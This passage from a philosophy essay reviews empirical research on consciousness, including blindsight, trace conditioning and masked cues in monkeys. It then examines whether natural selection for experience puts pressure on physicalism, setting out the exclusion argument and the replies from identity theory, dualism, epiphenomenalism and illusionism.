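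Recent work suggests that total blindness is less typical of these patients than it seemed. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, published in December 2025, compared eight people partly blinded by brain damage with eight people with normal vision. All eight patients reported some awareness or sensation on the blind side, and two reported perceiving the target there more than 90% of the time. Kim and Chong (2026), in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, review studies in which blindsight seemed to disappear when patients could choose among several degrees of clarity instead of answering "seen" or "not seen".

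Some patients also have nearly the opposite condition, called blindsense. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) describes people who can sense that something has appeared on their blind side but cannot say what or where it is, even when they have to guess. Half the patients in one group had blindsense. The concept is still controversial, but if these reports are accurate, an experience can occur without the visual abilities that usually go with it.

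On balance, blindsight is weaker evidence for unconscious abilities than its reputation suggests. If Phillips is right, it is not vision without experience. If he is wrong, it shows that people can make some visual choices without experience, but GY is still far from being a functional zombie, because he has lost so much ordinary vision that he walked into lamp-posts.

### Acting during a seizure

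Some people with epilepsy continue complicated activities while seemingly unconscious. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield described a pianist who kept playing through a seizure, a man who kept walking home along busy streets, and a driver who kept driving but sometimes found out later that he had run red lights. Philosophers discuss these cases together with complex partial seizures, which begin in one part of the brain and disrupt a person's awareness of their surroundings.

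The philosopher John Searle thought Penfield's patients were completely unconscious. He thought they could carry out routines but not respond flexibly or creatively, and suggested that consciousness adds this flexibility. The driver who went through red lights fits this suggestion. Block objected that nobody had shown the patients lacked experience. They may have seen the road and heard the piano while their ability to think about what they were doing was impaired.

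Block's objection is hard to answer, because the main evidence that the patients were unconscious is that they were unresponsive at the time and remembered little afterwards. People also forget most of their dreams, so remembering little doesn't show that the patients experienced nothing. Even if the seizures abolished all experience, they also disrupted the brain areas that people use to make plans and notice mistakes, so the loss of experience may not have caused the loss of flexibility.

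### Learning when to blink

Experiments on learning seemed to offer a more precise test. If a tone regularly comes before a puff of air to the eye, people learn to blink at the tone, just in time to protect the eye. In delay conditioning, the puff starts while the tone is still sounding. In trace conditioning, a silent gap separates the tone from the puff.

In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire compared healthy volunteers with amnesic patients who had damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to remember events. The patients learned delay conditioning at a normal rate but failed to learn trace conditioning with a gap of half a second to one second. Clark and Squire also asked the volunteers what they had noticed about the order of the sounds and puffs. Volunteers who had noticed the relation did no better at delay conditioning than those who hadn't, but only those who had noticed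 it succeeded at trace conditioning. Clark and Squire concluded that trace conditioning requires conscious knowledge and suggested using it to study awareness in animals.

The suggestion was influential, and learning across a gap became one of the abilities that Jablonka and Ginsburg associate with experience. However, both halves of the result have since been questioned. *In the Blink of an Eye* reports Lovibond and Shanks's argument that researchers had underestimated what people knew during delay conditioning, and so had not proven learning without awareness even there. People who understand the relation between tone and puff do better at eyeblink conditioning than people who don't, according to *Learning and Timing of Voluntary Blink Responses Match Eyeblink Conditioning*. This might be because they sometimes blink on purpose, which would make awareness look more important to the automatic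 learning than it is.

Michel's criticisms of the other half are more damaging. If awareness of the relation between tone and puff were what mattered, telling people about the relation should be enough, but people who have been told still fail at trace conditioning when they are distracted. Trace conditioning can also occur during quiet sleep and even under anaesthesia, when presumably nobody is aware that a tone predicts a puff. Michel suggests that trace conditioning is simply harder than delay conditioning, because the brain has to keep a signal going through the gap. Distraction weakens the signal, which is enough to spoil the harder task but not the easier one.

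Even Clark and Squire's original results provide little evidence about experience in the sense debated here. All the volunteers heard the tones and felt the puffs, but some did not know that one predicted the other, and that knowledge is a matter of access. An animal could have vivid experiences of sounds and puffs without ever working out how they were related.

### Arithmetic without awareness

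In 2012 Asael Sklar and colleagues reported that people can do sums they are not aware of seeing. They showed a subtraction such as 9 − 3 − 4 to one eye and rapidly changing, brightly coloured patterns to the other. The patterns can keep the subtraction out of awareness for a second or more. The participants then read out a visible number and were slightly quicker when it was the answer to the hidden subtraction. The researchers found no such effect for addition.

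If people could do this, it would undermine the idea that multi-step reasoning requires experience. But when Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the data in 2018, they found only weak evidence of any effect, and no good evidence that subtraction differed from addition. They also couldn't tell from the response times on individual trials whether the visible number had been the right answer, which one might expect to be possible if people were solving the sums. A direct replication had also failed to reproduce the original pattern.

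David Shanks identified a more general problem with experiments of this kind. Researchers usually test whether participants could see the hidden material and exclude those who score better than chance, but short tests are unreliable. Someone who can identify hidden items 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, will score 50% or less on a 32-item test about one time in six. The remaining group will therefore include some people who saw a little, and their glimpses may produce the supposedly unconscious effect.

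There is better evidence for simpler unconscious processes. In *A Cue from the Unconscious*, Reuss, Kiesel and colleagues (2012) used a symbol in the centre of a screen to indicate where the next target would probably appear. On half the trials, they masked the symbol with a pattern that prevented people from seeing it. People still responded faster when the masked symbol was right than when it was wrong, though the benefit was smaller than with visible symbols. So an unseen symbol can direct attention through its meaning, not only by attracting the eye to a flash.

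Even robust effects can be hard to interpret. In March 2026, *Reflexive attention can be driven by monocular cues without conscious access* reported that people detect a target faster when it appears to the same eye as an earlier cue, although they usually cannot tell which eye saw the cue. It proposed that information people were unaware of had guided their attention. Gayet (2026) replied in September, in *No need to invoke 'unconscious attention' to explain the perceptual advantage*, that a cue to one eye temporarily strengthens vision through that eye, which would speed up detection without any shift of attention. Gayet accepts the result, but the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

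### Seen and unseen cues in monkeys

Most of these studies test whether an unseen stimulus has the same effect as a seen one, only weaker. *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals* (Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues, 2021) instead describes a task in which the two have opposite effects. Thirty-six people chose between two treasure chests on a screen. A star appeared at one chest, and the reward was always in the other. When the star was easy to see, people soon learned to choose the opposite chest. When a mask followed the star after 17 or 33 milliseconds, they reported seeing no star and did worse than chance, because the star drew them to the wrong chest.

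Rhesus monkeys showed the same pattern. They learned the rule with visible stars, but with brief ones they chose correctly only 43.5% of the time and did not improve over hundreds of trials. In another version, monkeys and people had to look at a target that appeared on the side opposite the cue. Cues that lasted a quarter of a second made both species faster than uninformative cues did, while brief cues made them slower. Crump and Birch report in *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals* that the research as a whole involved four monkeys and 145 people. Ben-Haim and colleagues concluded that monkeys, like people, have both conscious and unconscious vision.

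Opposite effects are harder to explain away than weaker ones, because if brief cues were simply less useful, they should help less, not do harm. But Michel points out that a cue could be strong enough to attract attention and too weak to support learning a rule, which would produce the same results whether or not anyone experienced the cue.

Ben-Haim and colleagues tried to rule this out by telling some people about the brief cues partway through the experiment. Many of them then began to see the cues and did nearly as well as people with the long cues, although nothing on the screen had changed. Michel replies that people who know what to look for become more vigilant, which strengthens the signal in the brain even if the stulus stays the same. In a further experiment, people knew the rule from the beginning. They still did better than chance when they reported seeing the cue and worse than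 chance when they did not. This makes it less likely that unseen cues impaired performance only because people had failed to learn the rule, but the cues that people saw may still have produced stronger signals.

Other critics doubt that the monkeys' behaviour reveals anything about their experience. Hampton, in *Animal consciousness*, asks why looking away from a star would require consciousness, given that people can learn grammatical patterns and complex movements unconsciously. Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, calls the argument circular. We know that people perceive the long cues consciously because they say so, but the dispute is about whether an animal that responds like a person also has similar experiences.

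Gutfreund's criticism applies to the conclusion about monkeys, not to the human results. In people, awareness of the cue was associated with the ability to act against its pull, which GY seemed to lack on his blind side. This is some evidence that conscious processing helps people override an automatic response. It would be more convincing if strengthening an unseen cue made performance worse, as happened with GY, because a stronger signal should normally help.

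### Crabs, bees and trade-offs

Since animals cannot report their experiences, much of the research on animal pain looks for behaviour that is more than a reflex. In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Only shocked crabs left their shells, and shocked crabs were less likely to leave if the shell was of a species they prefer. Most of the shocked crabs stayed in their shells. When the experimenters later offered them a new shell, they approached it faster than unshocked crabs did, examined it more briefly and were more likely to move in.

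Matilda Gibbons and colleagues found a similar trade-off in bumblebees in 2022. Their bees could drink sugar solution from unheated feeders or from feeders heated to 55°C, and each kind had its own colour. When the unheated feeders contained plenty of sugar, the bees avoided the hot ones. As the researchers reduced the sugar in the unheated feeders, the bees drank more from the hot ones. The bees chose feeders by the colours they had learned, so the trade-off must have involved the brain and not only the nerves that detect heat.

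These experiments show that crabs and bees weigh harm against other things, but the weighing need not be felt, as with the common currency. To use trade-offs as a test for feeling, we would need evidence that people cannot make them about harms they do not feel, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would provide it. Trade-offs might still be modest evidence of feeling if they are more common in animals that feel than in animals that do not.

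### Separating awareness from a strong signal

Michel thinks that most of this research has the same confound. He defines signal strength as how easily a subject can discriminate a feature of a stimulus. Masks, faint images and distractions all make people unaware of something by weakening its signal. People can be expected to fail at demanding tasks when the signal is weak, so their failure doesn't show that the missing experience would have helped. He compares this to competing with an Olympic weightlifter, where the difference in strength would not show with a 20-gram weight but would be obvious with a heavy one.

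Skora and colleagues found that people could not use masked images to learn which actions bring rewards, and concluded that such learning requires consciousness. But Kato and colleagues found that monkeys with blindsight learned to look towards a hidden area of a screen using a cue on their blind side. The monkeys apparently did not know that the cue had appeared, because they went on searching after they had found the right place. If the monkeys were unaware of the cue, the people probably failed because the masked images were too weak, not because they lacked conscious experience of them.

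One remedy is to compare conditions in which people discriminate equally well but differ in awareness. Persaud and colleagues did this with GY in 2011 by adjusting the stimuli until he was equally accurate on both sides. He was still worse at betting on his answers about his blind side. Michel takes this as preliminary evidence that judging one's own accuracy depends on consciousness. Phillips is more sceptical, because the best betting strategy did not require GY to judge his accuracy, and someone who felt unsure might just have been reluctant to bet.

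Equal accuracy also does not guarantee equal processing. Phillips points out that a colour-blind driver can recognise a red traffic light from its position, so two drivers can do equally well while seeing the light differently. GY may likewise score the same on both sides while using different information on each.

In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raises a deeper objection, that making signal strength equal may remove part of what we want to study. People are a centimetre or two taller in the morning than at night, because the tissue between their bones compresses during the day. Suppose someone studied the effect of height on basketball by comparing the same players in the morning and the evening, so that bone length stayed constant. They would find hardly any effect, because they would have eliminated nearly all the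 differences in height. If being conscious of something partly consists in being able to discriminate it, as global workspace theory seems to imply, equalising people's ability to discriminate could hide the benefits of consciousness in the same way.

Michel answers that signal strength and awareness can vary separately, as in blindsight, so they cannot be the same. Schwitzgebel agrees that they are different but points out that bone length and height can also vary separately. If an ability remains after researchers match signal strength, we can be fairly confident that it doesn't depend on the remaining difference in awareness, but it may still depend on the part of consciousness that the matching removed. The result is more informative if the ability disappears, because something other than signal strength must have been responsible for it.

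Experimenters can avoid weakening the stimulus by studying people whose experiences differ for other reasons. People with aphantasia report that they cannot form mental images. Michel notes that they still remember the angle of a pattern as well as other people do, and that researchers can work out the remembered angle from activity in their visual cortex. The more accurately this activity represents the angle, the better they do on the memory task. Apparently the brain can hold visual information for a task without producing an image the person experiences, though this conclusion again relies on people describing their experiences accurately.

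Another approach is to keep the stimulus constant and sort the trials by whether people report seeing it. Brain activity just before a stimulus appears affects how visible people say it is, without affecting how well they discriminate it. The same activity also makes people more likely to report a stimulus when there is none, so this may not be the ideal comparison it appears to be. The activity may change how readily people say "yes" without changing their experience. *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* uses simulations and brain recordings to raise this worry about the many brain studies that sort trials by reported awareness.

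Crump and Birch propose a test that requires no words, in which researchers would gradually lengthen a stimulus and look for a sudden change in what an animal can do with it. Suppose bees suddenly became able to look away from a misleading cue once it lasted 50 milliseconds. If the same threshold appeared when they had to link two stimuli separated in time, combine sight with smell, and reverse something they had learned, a single kind of processing would probably underlie all these abilities. Critics could still say that each task happened to require a signal of that strength, but this would become less believable with each new task that showed the same threshold.

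The most useful experiment on people would combine several of these precautions. Researchers would keep the stimulus the same, match how well people discriminate it, let them report degrees of clarity, and separately measure their willingness to say "yes". They would then compare several abilities between trials with more and less awareness, including the ability to act against a misleading cue. If that ability depended on awareness while others did not, we would have a much better idea of what conscious processing contributes.

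Even then, the brain would presumably be in a different state on the trials with more awareness, and a defender of the by-product view could attribute the extra ability to that state. Better controls can narrow the difference between the two brain states, but if physicalism is true, they can't eliminate it.

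## Why does the hypothesis put pressure on physicalism?

A physicalist who thinks that selection favoured the feeling of a burn, and not only the brain state that goes with it, seems to be counting two things where physicalism allows only one. The words "and not only the brain state" seem to add nothing unless the feeling is something more than the brain state, which would make physicalism hard to defend.

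### Five claims that cannot all be true

The difficulty comes from a conflict between five claims, all of which have some appeal:

- Distinctness: experience is distinct from every physical state and every functional state.
- Completeness: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
- No double causation: behaviour that has a sufficient physical cause does not regularly have a second, separate cause as well.
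- Effects: there can be selection for experience only if experience affects behaviour.
- Selection: there was selection for experience.

If natural selection favoured felt pain, then pain must have affected what ancestral animals did, for example by making them step back from fires. Stepping back is a movement of muscles, so if physics is complete, it had a sufficient physical cause, presumably some activity in the brain. If experience is distinct from everything physical, the pain was not that activity, so the step had two causes. Selection works on effects that recur in many animals over many generations, so behaviour must regularly have had two causes, which contradicts the claim that there is no double causation.

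Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, states completeness in terms of immediate causes. At every stage leading to the step, something physical is already enough to produce the next stage. This rules out the reply that the brain activity causes the pain and the pain then causes the step, because the pain isn't needed to produce any stage.

This reasoning centres on the exclusion argument, which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim made famous. Kim assumed that pains and beliefs affect what people do, and argued that they could not do so if they were separate from the physical causes of behaviour. The selection hypothesis replaces this common-sense assumption with a claim about the evolutionary history of animals. Epiphenomenalists can dismiss common sense as an illusion, but they would find it harder to dismiss good evidence that experience was selected for.

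The claim about effects follows almost directly from what "selection for" means, provided that "behaviour" covers anything an animal's body does. Most philosophers therefore reject one of the other four claims.

### One thing under two names

Identity theorists deny that experience is distinct from the physical. In the 1960s David Lewis and David Armstrong argued that we pick out mental states by their causes and effects. If physiologists find that a certain brain state has the causes and effects of pain, then pain is that brain state. On this view, the pain and the brain state are a single cause of the animal's step back from the fire, so selection for the brain state is selection for the pain.

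This removes the conflict, but it doesn't show that experience was selected for. *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* points out that the brain states identical to experiences could themselves be by-products or accidents. The identity theory also has trouble with creatures whose brains are organised very differently from ours. If an octopus can feel pain, for example, it is hard to say which physical state pain is.

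In *Consciousness Cannot Have Evolved*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, the computer scientist and philosopher Bernardo Kastrup argues that physicalists are not entitled to the identification. He says that they describe everything in terms of quantities, such as mass and charge, and hold that only quantities produce effects, but that experience is a matter of qualities. You could tell Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, that red light oscillates about 430 trillion times a second, and she still wouldn't know what it is like to see red. If physicalism is true, experience can't do anything, so selection can't have favoured it. Kastrup concludes that experience did not evolve and must have existed from the beginning.

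The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne replied in his blog post *Muddled philosopher* (2020) that Kastrup had confused evolution with natural selection. Coyne argued that experience could have spread by drift, or as a by-product like the red colour of blood. He added that experience depends on the brain, so it must have evolved if the brain did, whether or not it was useful. He also thought experience might well be useful, since people who enjoy sex have more of it and leave more children.

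Kastrup (2020) answered that something as remarkable as experience could hardly be a by-product. Brains became complex to process information, and he sees no reason why this complexity should also produce feelings. He added that if useless traits of any complexity can evolve, the theory of evolution rules nothing out. This last point is wrong, because biologists can test whether a particular trait is a by-product, for example by checking whether it appears wherever the useful trait does. But he is right that Coyne's remark about sex doesn't address the problem, because Coyne doesn't explain why we should think the pleasure itself, and not just the brain activity that goes with it, leads people to have children.

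Coyne could have said that the pleasure is the brain activity. Kastrup's argument would then depend on the example of Helen Keller, which is weaker than it looks. Coyne quotes the philosopher Patricia Churchland's observation that a student can learn everything about the causes of pregnancy without becoming pregnant. In the same way, reading about a brain state does not put your own brain into it. Kastrup might reply that Keller lacks knowledge of what red is like as well as the experience. An identity theorist can agree and say that she lacks one way of knowing about a state that science could also teach her about. Kastrup's argument does show that experience would have no function if it were distinct from everything that physics describes. But he needs a separate argument that it is distinct, because a physicalist denies this.

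### Pain as a higher-level property

Many physicalists want to say that people and octopuses can have the same kind of pain although their brains differ. According to their view, called non-reductive physicalism, pain is a higher-level property that one kind of activity produces in us and another might produce in an octopus, but the physical facts still settle whether an animal is in pain.

Kim used the exclusion argument against this view too. In *Exclusion Excluded*, Weslake (2024) presents the problem as a conflict among four claims: mental properties differ from physical ones, physical properties completely explain every event, mental properties also explain some events, and a complete explanation of one kind excludes any other. If Kim is right, the pain of an ancestral animal added nothing to the effects of its brain activity, and non-reductive physicalists have to agree with epiphenomenalists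 that experience is a by-product.

The usual reply is that this standard would rule out too many ordinary causes. List and Stoljar, in *Does the exclusion argument put any pressure on dualism?*, borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo about a pigeon named Sophie, who has learned to peck at red cards. When she is shown a scarlet card, its being scarlet is enough to make her peck. Being red is a different property, but it clearly matters too. Both properties can be causes of the peck because nothing can be scarlet without being red. Similarly, if an animal in a certain brain state must be in pain, both the brain state and the pain can be causes of its behaviour.

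Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober reached a similar conclusion in *Epiphenomenalism: The Dos and the Don'ts* (2007) by asking how one would test whether something has effects. Their model was an experiment by the nineteenth-century biologist August Weismann, who cut off the tails of mice for several generations and found that their young still grew normal ones. This changed the parents' tails without changing the hereditary material in their eggs and sperm, which might have influenced the tails of both generations. Weismann could therefore tell that the length of a parent's tail made no difference to its offspring.

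Kim's critics and defenders often imagine a similar test for pain, in which we remove the pain, keep the brain activity the same and see whether the animal still steps back. Shapiro and Sober reply that this is the wrong test for a higher-level property. The animal's pain on that occasion consists of the brain activity, so we can't change the pain without changing the activity. The brain activity is therefore not a separate cause of both the pain and the movement, in the way that the hereditary material might have been a separate cause of both sets of tails. Similarly, the sensible way to test whether the total weight of a bag of apples broke the handle is to take out some apples, because you can't reduce the total while every apple and the bag itself stay the same weight.

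Testing the hypothesis seemed to require an experiment that removes the feeling and leaves the functional state unchanged. Such an experiment may be impossible even in principle. If so, our inability to perform it is not evidence that experience is useless.

*Defending the piggyback principle against Shapiro and Sober's empirical approach* (Baltimore, 2010) defends the principle behind Kim's argument, which is that a higher-level property with no causal powers beyond those of its physical basis causes nothing, unless it is identical with that basis. Shapiro and Sober's test leaves open whether the higher-level property causes anything, because taking apples out of the bag changes the individual weights as well as the total, and any experiment on pain changes the brain as well as the pain. But the principle would also threaten many explanations in biology. Selection favoured the heart's pumping,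 even though pumping has no powers beyond those of the moving muscle and blood, and different animals' hearts pump by different arrangements of muscle.

Kim could answer that a heart's pumping is simply its doing a certain job, so once we know how the muscle does that job in a particular animal, no further fact about pumping remains. He thought this account would also work for beliefs and desires, but not for how experiences feel. According to the publisher's summary of his book *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, he held that similarities and differences between experiences could still have effects. If he was right, natural selection could have favoured red looking different from green, but not red looking the way it does.

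According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his reasoning has a gap. Even if we can't define a feeling by what it does, as we can define pumping, the feeling might depend on the physical in some other way that a physicalist could accept. Non-reductive physicalists therefore have a good defence of the idea that experience was selected for, but it works only if the physical facts guarantee the feelings, and nobody has explained how they do.

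### Letting experience move matter

Interactionists keep the idea that experience is distinct from the physical and give up the completeness of physics. Popper and Eccles held this view, which makes selection for experience easy to understand. If felt pain affects the nervous system in a way that nothing physical would have, animals with useful pains will outbreed the rest. But there is evidence that no such effects occur.

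Completeness has not always seemed plausible. Descartes believed that nature conserves the total of each body's mass multiplied by its speed. Suppose that a particle with a mass of 2 is moving east at a speed of 3, and the mind turns it north without changing its speed. The product is 6 before and after, so the mind has broken no law that Descartes recognised. Gottfried Leibniz objected that nature conserves momentum, which has a direction as well as a size. The mind has turned six units of eastward momentum into six units of northward momentum, and nothing has recoiled to balance the change. Leibniz thought that particles affect one another only by collision, according to strict laws, so the mind could not affect them. He held that God had arranged for minds and bodies to keep in step without affecting each other, so he did not conclude that the mind is physical.

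Isaac Newton's physics once again allowed the mind to affect matter. It included forces such as gravity, which act without collisions, and put no limit on how many kinds of force there might be. His followers readily added special forces for living and thinking things. In the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists established that energy is conserved. This still allowed mental forces, provided that they followed strict laws and returned any energy they took. The phrase "nervous energy" is a relic of the idea that the mind stores energy and releases it in action.

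Papineau thinks the most important evidence came later, from physiology and molecular biology. During the twentieth century, researchers learned a great deal about what happens inside cells, including nerve cells, and found nothing that seemed to require forces other than those that also act outside living things. Most scientists stopped believing in mental forces for this reason.

This argument relies on a failure to find something, so it is only as good as the search. No one has followed every relevant nerve cell in an animal while it makes a decision, and a small influence might have escaped notice. A small influence could be enough, since a trait can spread with an advantage of only 1%. But interactionists who believe in selection for experience can't claim that the influence is too hard to detect. It must have been regular, inherited and useful in a great many animals, so we would expect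 physiologists who study ordinary nerve cells to find it eventually.

Eccles later proposed that the mind alters the probability that nerve endings release their chemical messengers. In quantum mechanics, some events have no sufficient cause, but Papineau points out that physical conditions still fix their probabilities. If the physical state of a nerve ending gives it a 30% chance of releasing its messengers and a pain raises this to 40%, physical conditions alone have not fixed the probability. Eccles's proposal is therefore still incompatible with completeness. If it is correct, nerve endings in conscious brains will depart from the probabilities given by physical theory, but nobody has found such a departure.

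It is also unclear what "physical" means here. Today's physics is probably unfinished, and if the word refers to whatever a future physics will include, that might include minds. Papineau suggests counting as physical anything that is not essentially mental or biological. Completeness then means that causes we can identify without mentioning minds or life are enough to explain how bodies move, which is all the exclusion argument requires. *Causation in Physics and in Physicalism* examines the worry that fundamental physics may not describe causes at all. This could force physicalists to restate the argument, but it would not help interactionists much, because physical laws could still fix how likely each movement is.

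### Two causes for every action

A dualist who accepts completeness can still say that the pain and the brain activity both cause the movement. Some events do have two sufficient causes, such as the death of a man hit at the same moment by a bullet and a bolt of lightning, either of which would have killed him. Papineau objects that such cases are coincidences, whereas the pain and the brain activity would have to coincide every time. But most contemporary dualists believe in psychophysical laws that would explain this by ensuring that the pain occurs whenever the brain activity does.

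A more serious difficulty is that the second cause would be redundant. Just as the bullet would have killed the man without the lightning, the brain activity would have moved the animal without the pain. A redundant part can sometimes be useful as a reserve, like a second kidney, but pain could not be a reserve for the brain activity if pain never occurred without that activity. So even if we agree to call the pain a cause of the movement, it is hard to see what advantage it gave, and there can't be selection for a property that gives no advantage.

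List and Stoljar think that dualists can do better by copying the non-reductive physicalists. In one of their examples, a committee of professors decides who gets a permanent job at a university. When the committee rejects an applicant, so does the university, and both decisions cause the loss of the job. The decisions are separate in quite a strong sense, because under different rules the professors could have voted the same way without settling anything. But the professors' decision doesn't make the university's redundant. Perhaps, then, a pain and a brain state that are tied together by the laws of nature can also share an effect.

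Vaassen, in *Dualism and Exclusion*, accepts what they say about the university but denies that dualists can use it. He asks what would have happened if one of the causes had been absent and everything else had stayed as similar as possible. For the university not to have rejected the applicant, either the professors' votes or the university's rules would have had to be different. Changing the rules would have affected many other decisions too, so the more similar case is the one with a different vote, and there the applicant keeps the job. On the dualist's view, by contrast, a tiny local failure of a psychophysical law could remove your pain and leave every physical fact as it was. You would still wince, so the wince depends on your brain state and not on your pain.

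Dualists may say that we should keep the laws fixed, in which case without the pain there would have been no such brain activity, and so no wince. But the same reasoning would show that barometers cause storms. If a working barometer had not fallen, there would have been no storm, although falling air pressure causes both. Vaassen seems to be right, at least about dualists who think that the psychophysical laws could have been different.

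White (2018), in *Metaphysical Necessity Dualism*, defends a dualism in which those laws could not have been different. This meets the objection, but it also makes zombies impossible. Someone who became a dualist because zombies seemed possible would have to give up that reason, and would end up with a view not far from non-reductive physicalism.

### How could we report experiences that do nothing?

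Epiphenomenalists avoid the conflict by denying that there was selection for experience. They can accept all the physical and physiological explanations of behaviour, but they have to explain how people can talk about their experiences. When someone says "I am in terrible pain", movements of the lips and tongue produce the words. If the pain has no physical effects, it did not help to cause those movements. It looks as though the person would have said the same thing without any pain, in which case the report is no evidence that they are in pain. By the same reasoning, epiphenomenalists would defend their theory in the same words if no one had ever felt anything.

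The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *Epiphenomenalism* gives several answers. One is that a report can carry information about something that did not cause it. We learn about an approaching storm from a falling barometer, although the storm did not make it fall. Epiphenomenalists hold that the same brain activity causes both the pain and the words, so under normal conditions people say that they are in pain only when they are. The entry adds that interactionists are not much better off, because on their view too the words come directly from a brain state, and nothing in that state shows whether a pain came before it.

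Another answer concerns how people learn words for sensations. A child sees something red and hears an adult say "red", and the child's brain comes to connect the two. If the brain activity that red things produce also causes the sensation of red, the child's reports will normally match the sensations, even though the sensations played no part in the learning. Chalmers's answer is that people are directly acquainted with their experiences, and that an experience is part of the belief someone has about it, so the experience can justify the belief without causing it.

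The replies show that our reports could be true if epiphenomenalism were, but they are less successful at showing how we could know that our reports are true. We trust a barometer because people have compared barometers with the weather, but nobody can compare reports with experiences without relying on more reports or on memories. According to the encyclopedia entry, Michael Pauen developed this objection in 2006. Epiphenomenalists hold that the laws linking brains to feelings are independent of the laws of physics, so a world could have our physics without those linking laws. People there would remember having had experiences, just as we do. Epiphenomenalists need evidence that we don't live in that world, but their evidence would consist of memories that the experiences did nothing to produce.

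Selection makes the problem a little worse. It can explain why people's reports match their injuries, because accurate cries for help are useful, but if feelings have no effects, it can't explain why the reports also match the feelings. Epiphenomenalists have to attribute both this match and the match between pain and harm that worried James to the psychophysical laws. An identity theorist doesn't need a separate explanation for the match between reports and feelings, because on that view the pain is the brain state that causes the report.

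### Denying that there is anything to explain

Illusionists think the conflict starts from a mistake about what experience is. They accept that people are injured, suffer and say that it hurts, but they deny that anyone has experience in the disputed sense of a private quality that goes beyond what the brain does. On their view, the brain's states seem to have such a quality because the brain represents them in a simplified way. Dennett is the best-known defender of a view of this kind.

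Illusionism fits easily with completeness and can explain reports of experience, since the brain's representations of itself cause them. If there is no experience in the disputed sense, there was no selection for it, but we can still ask whether the illusion was an adaptation or a by-product. An animal whose injuries seemed to it to have a dreadful and indescribable quality might protect itself better than one whose brain merely registered damage. Or the illusion might be a by-product of an efficient way for the brain to keep track of itself.

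The obvious objection to illusionism is that a pain which seems dreadful is dreadful. With most illusions we can separate how things seem from how they are, as when a straight stick looks bent in water, but seeming to hurt is apparently all there is to hurting. *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* sets such views aside because they "miss something". Illusionists reply that "seeming" here just means that the brain represents something, perhaps falsely. This reply is consistent, but accepting it means doubting what people are least inclined to doubt, and many would sooner give up completeness. Illusionists still have to explain why the illusion is so convincing.

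### Did experience begin suddenly?

Complex nervous systems evolved gradually. If experience is physical, we would expect it to have evolved gradually too, yet many people think that a creature either feels something or feels nothing. Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, observes that it would look like dualism if experience suddenly switched on while the biology was changing smoothly.

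The hypothesis that experience was selected for makes such a switch even stranger. Suppose that feeling required at least 10,000 connections of a certain kind between nerve cells, and that a mutation took one animal from 9,999 to 10,000. If the new feeling was useful, it must have changed the animal's behaviour. If the change was much larger than one extra connection would normally produce, something other than the connections seems to have helped cause it. If it wasn't, it is unclear what the sudden arrival of feeling contributed.

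A physicalist can avoid this in two ways. The first is to suppose that the biology also changed suddenly. Water can cool steadily and then freeze, and Godfrey-Smith allows that a nervous system could in principle change in a similar way. One more connection might then let activity spread through the whole network, which would alter both the animal's feelings and its behaviour.

The other way, which Godfrey-Smith prefers, is to accept that experience comes in degrees. He compares it to height, where no exact point separates tall people from the rest, although he thinks experience varies along many dimensions rather than one. Experience of this kind could still have developed recently, though slowly, and in only a few groups of animals, if it depends on something sophisticated such as working memory. Gradual development also fits natural selection, which could have favoured animals that felt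 slightly more than their relatives at each stage.

We struggle, though, to imagine an animal for which experience is partly present and partly absent. A dim or confused experience is still an experience, just as a dim light is still on, so waking from sleep does not give us an example. Godfrey-Smith accepts that his view requires such in-between stages. Our failure to imagine them is not strong evidence against them, since we imagine everything as fully conscious people. But anyone who is sure that they are impossible and finds no sudden change in the biology has some reason to think that experience is not physical. That reason depends on experience being all-or-nothing, and it would be just as good if experience had never been useful.

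### Does the hypothesis favour dualism?

For someone with an open mind, evidence that experience was selected for should make dualism less likely. Suppose a person gives physicalism a probability of 70%, epiphenomenalism 20% and interactionism 10%, so that dualism has 30%. Learning that experience was selected for rules out epiphenomenalism. If this discovery was equally likely under physicalism and interactionism, physicalism rises to 87.5% and dualism falls to 12.5%. Even if it was only half as likely under physicalism as under interactionism, dualism falls to about 22%. Dualism becomes less likely because experience has effects, according to the hypothesis, and completeness makes it hard for anything non-physical to have them.

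The result is different for someone who is already certain that experience is distinct from everything physical. This person must choose between epiphenomenalism and interactionism, and the same discovery rules out epiphenomenalism. The hypothesis seems to lead physicalists towards dualism only when they state it in a way that already assumes experience is not physical, by saying that selection favoured the feeling as opposed to anything physical.

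It is still unclear whether a physicalist can make sense of the claim that selection favoured experience rather than function. A functionalist cannot, because on that view pain just is a functional state, and the claim would be like saying that someone drank water rather than H₂O.

But a physicalist could identify pain with one particular way of detecting and responding to damage. If that way used less energy or broke down less often than others that did the same job, it could have spread in their place, as in the example of the two foragers. In this sense, selection could have favoured experience rather than function even if experience is entirely physical.

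Even then, the benefit would have to depend on what makes the state a pain, not on some other feature, such as short connections. No one has yet shown this for any experience.

Some people think pain spread because it hurts, and they will feel that an explanation in terms of energy or reliability leaves out the hurting. An identity theorist will say that the explanation includes the hurting under a different description. Russellian monists, who think experience is what some physical causes are like in themselves, hope to give the hurting itself a role without breaking any physical law.

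## Does any theory of mind explain why harm hurts and food pleases?

James argued that natural selection can explain why harm hurts and food pleases, but only if pleasures and pains affect what animals do. They do under physicalism and interactionism, so both theories seem able to explain why burns hurt. Under epiphenomenalism, they have no effects. William Robinson and Joseph Corabi doubt that physicalism and interactionism do any better than epiphenomenalism. Corabi had defended James against Robinson in 2008, but he had changed his mind by the time he published *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument* (2014).

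They object that selection produces the correlations only if pain already makes animals avoid things and pleasure already makes them pursue things. Spencer, whose explanation James adopted, assumed this when he said that animals that enjoyed what harmed them died out.

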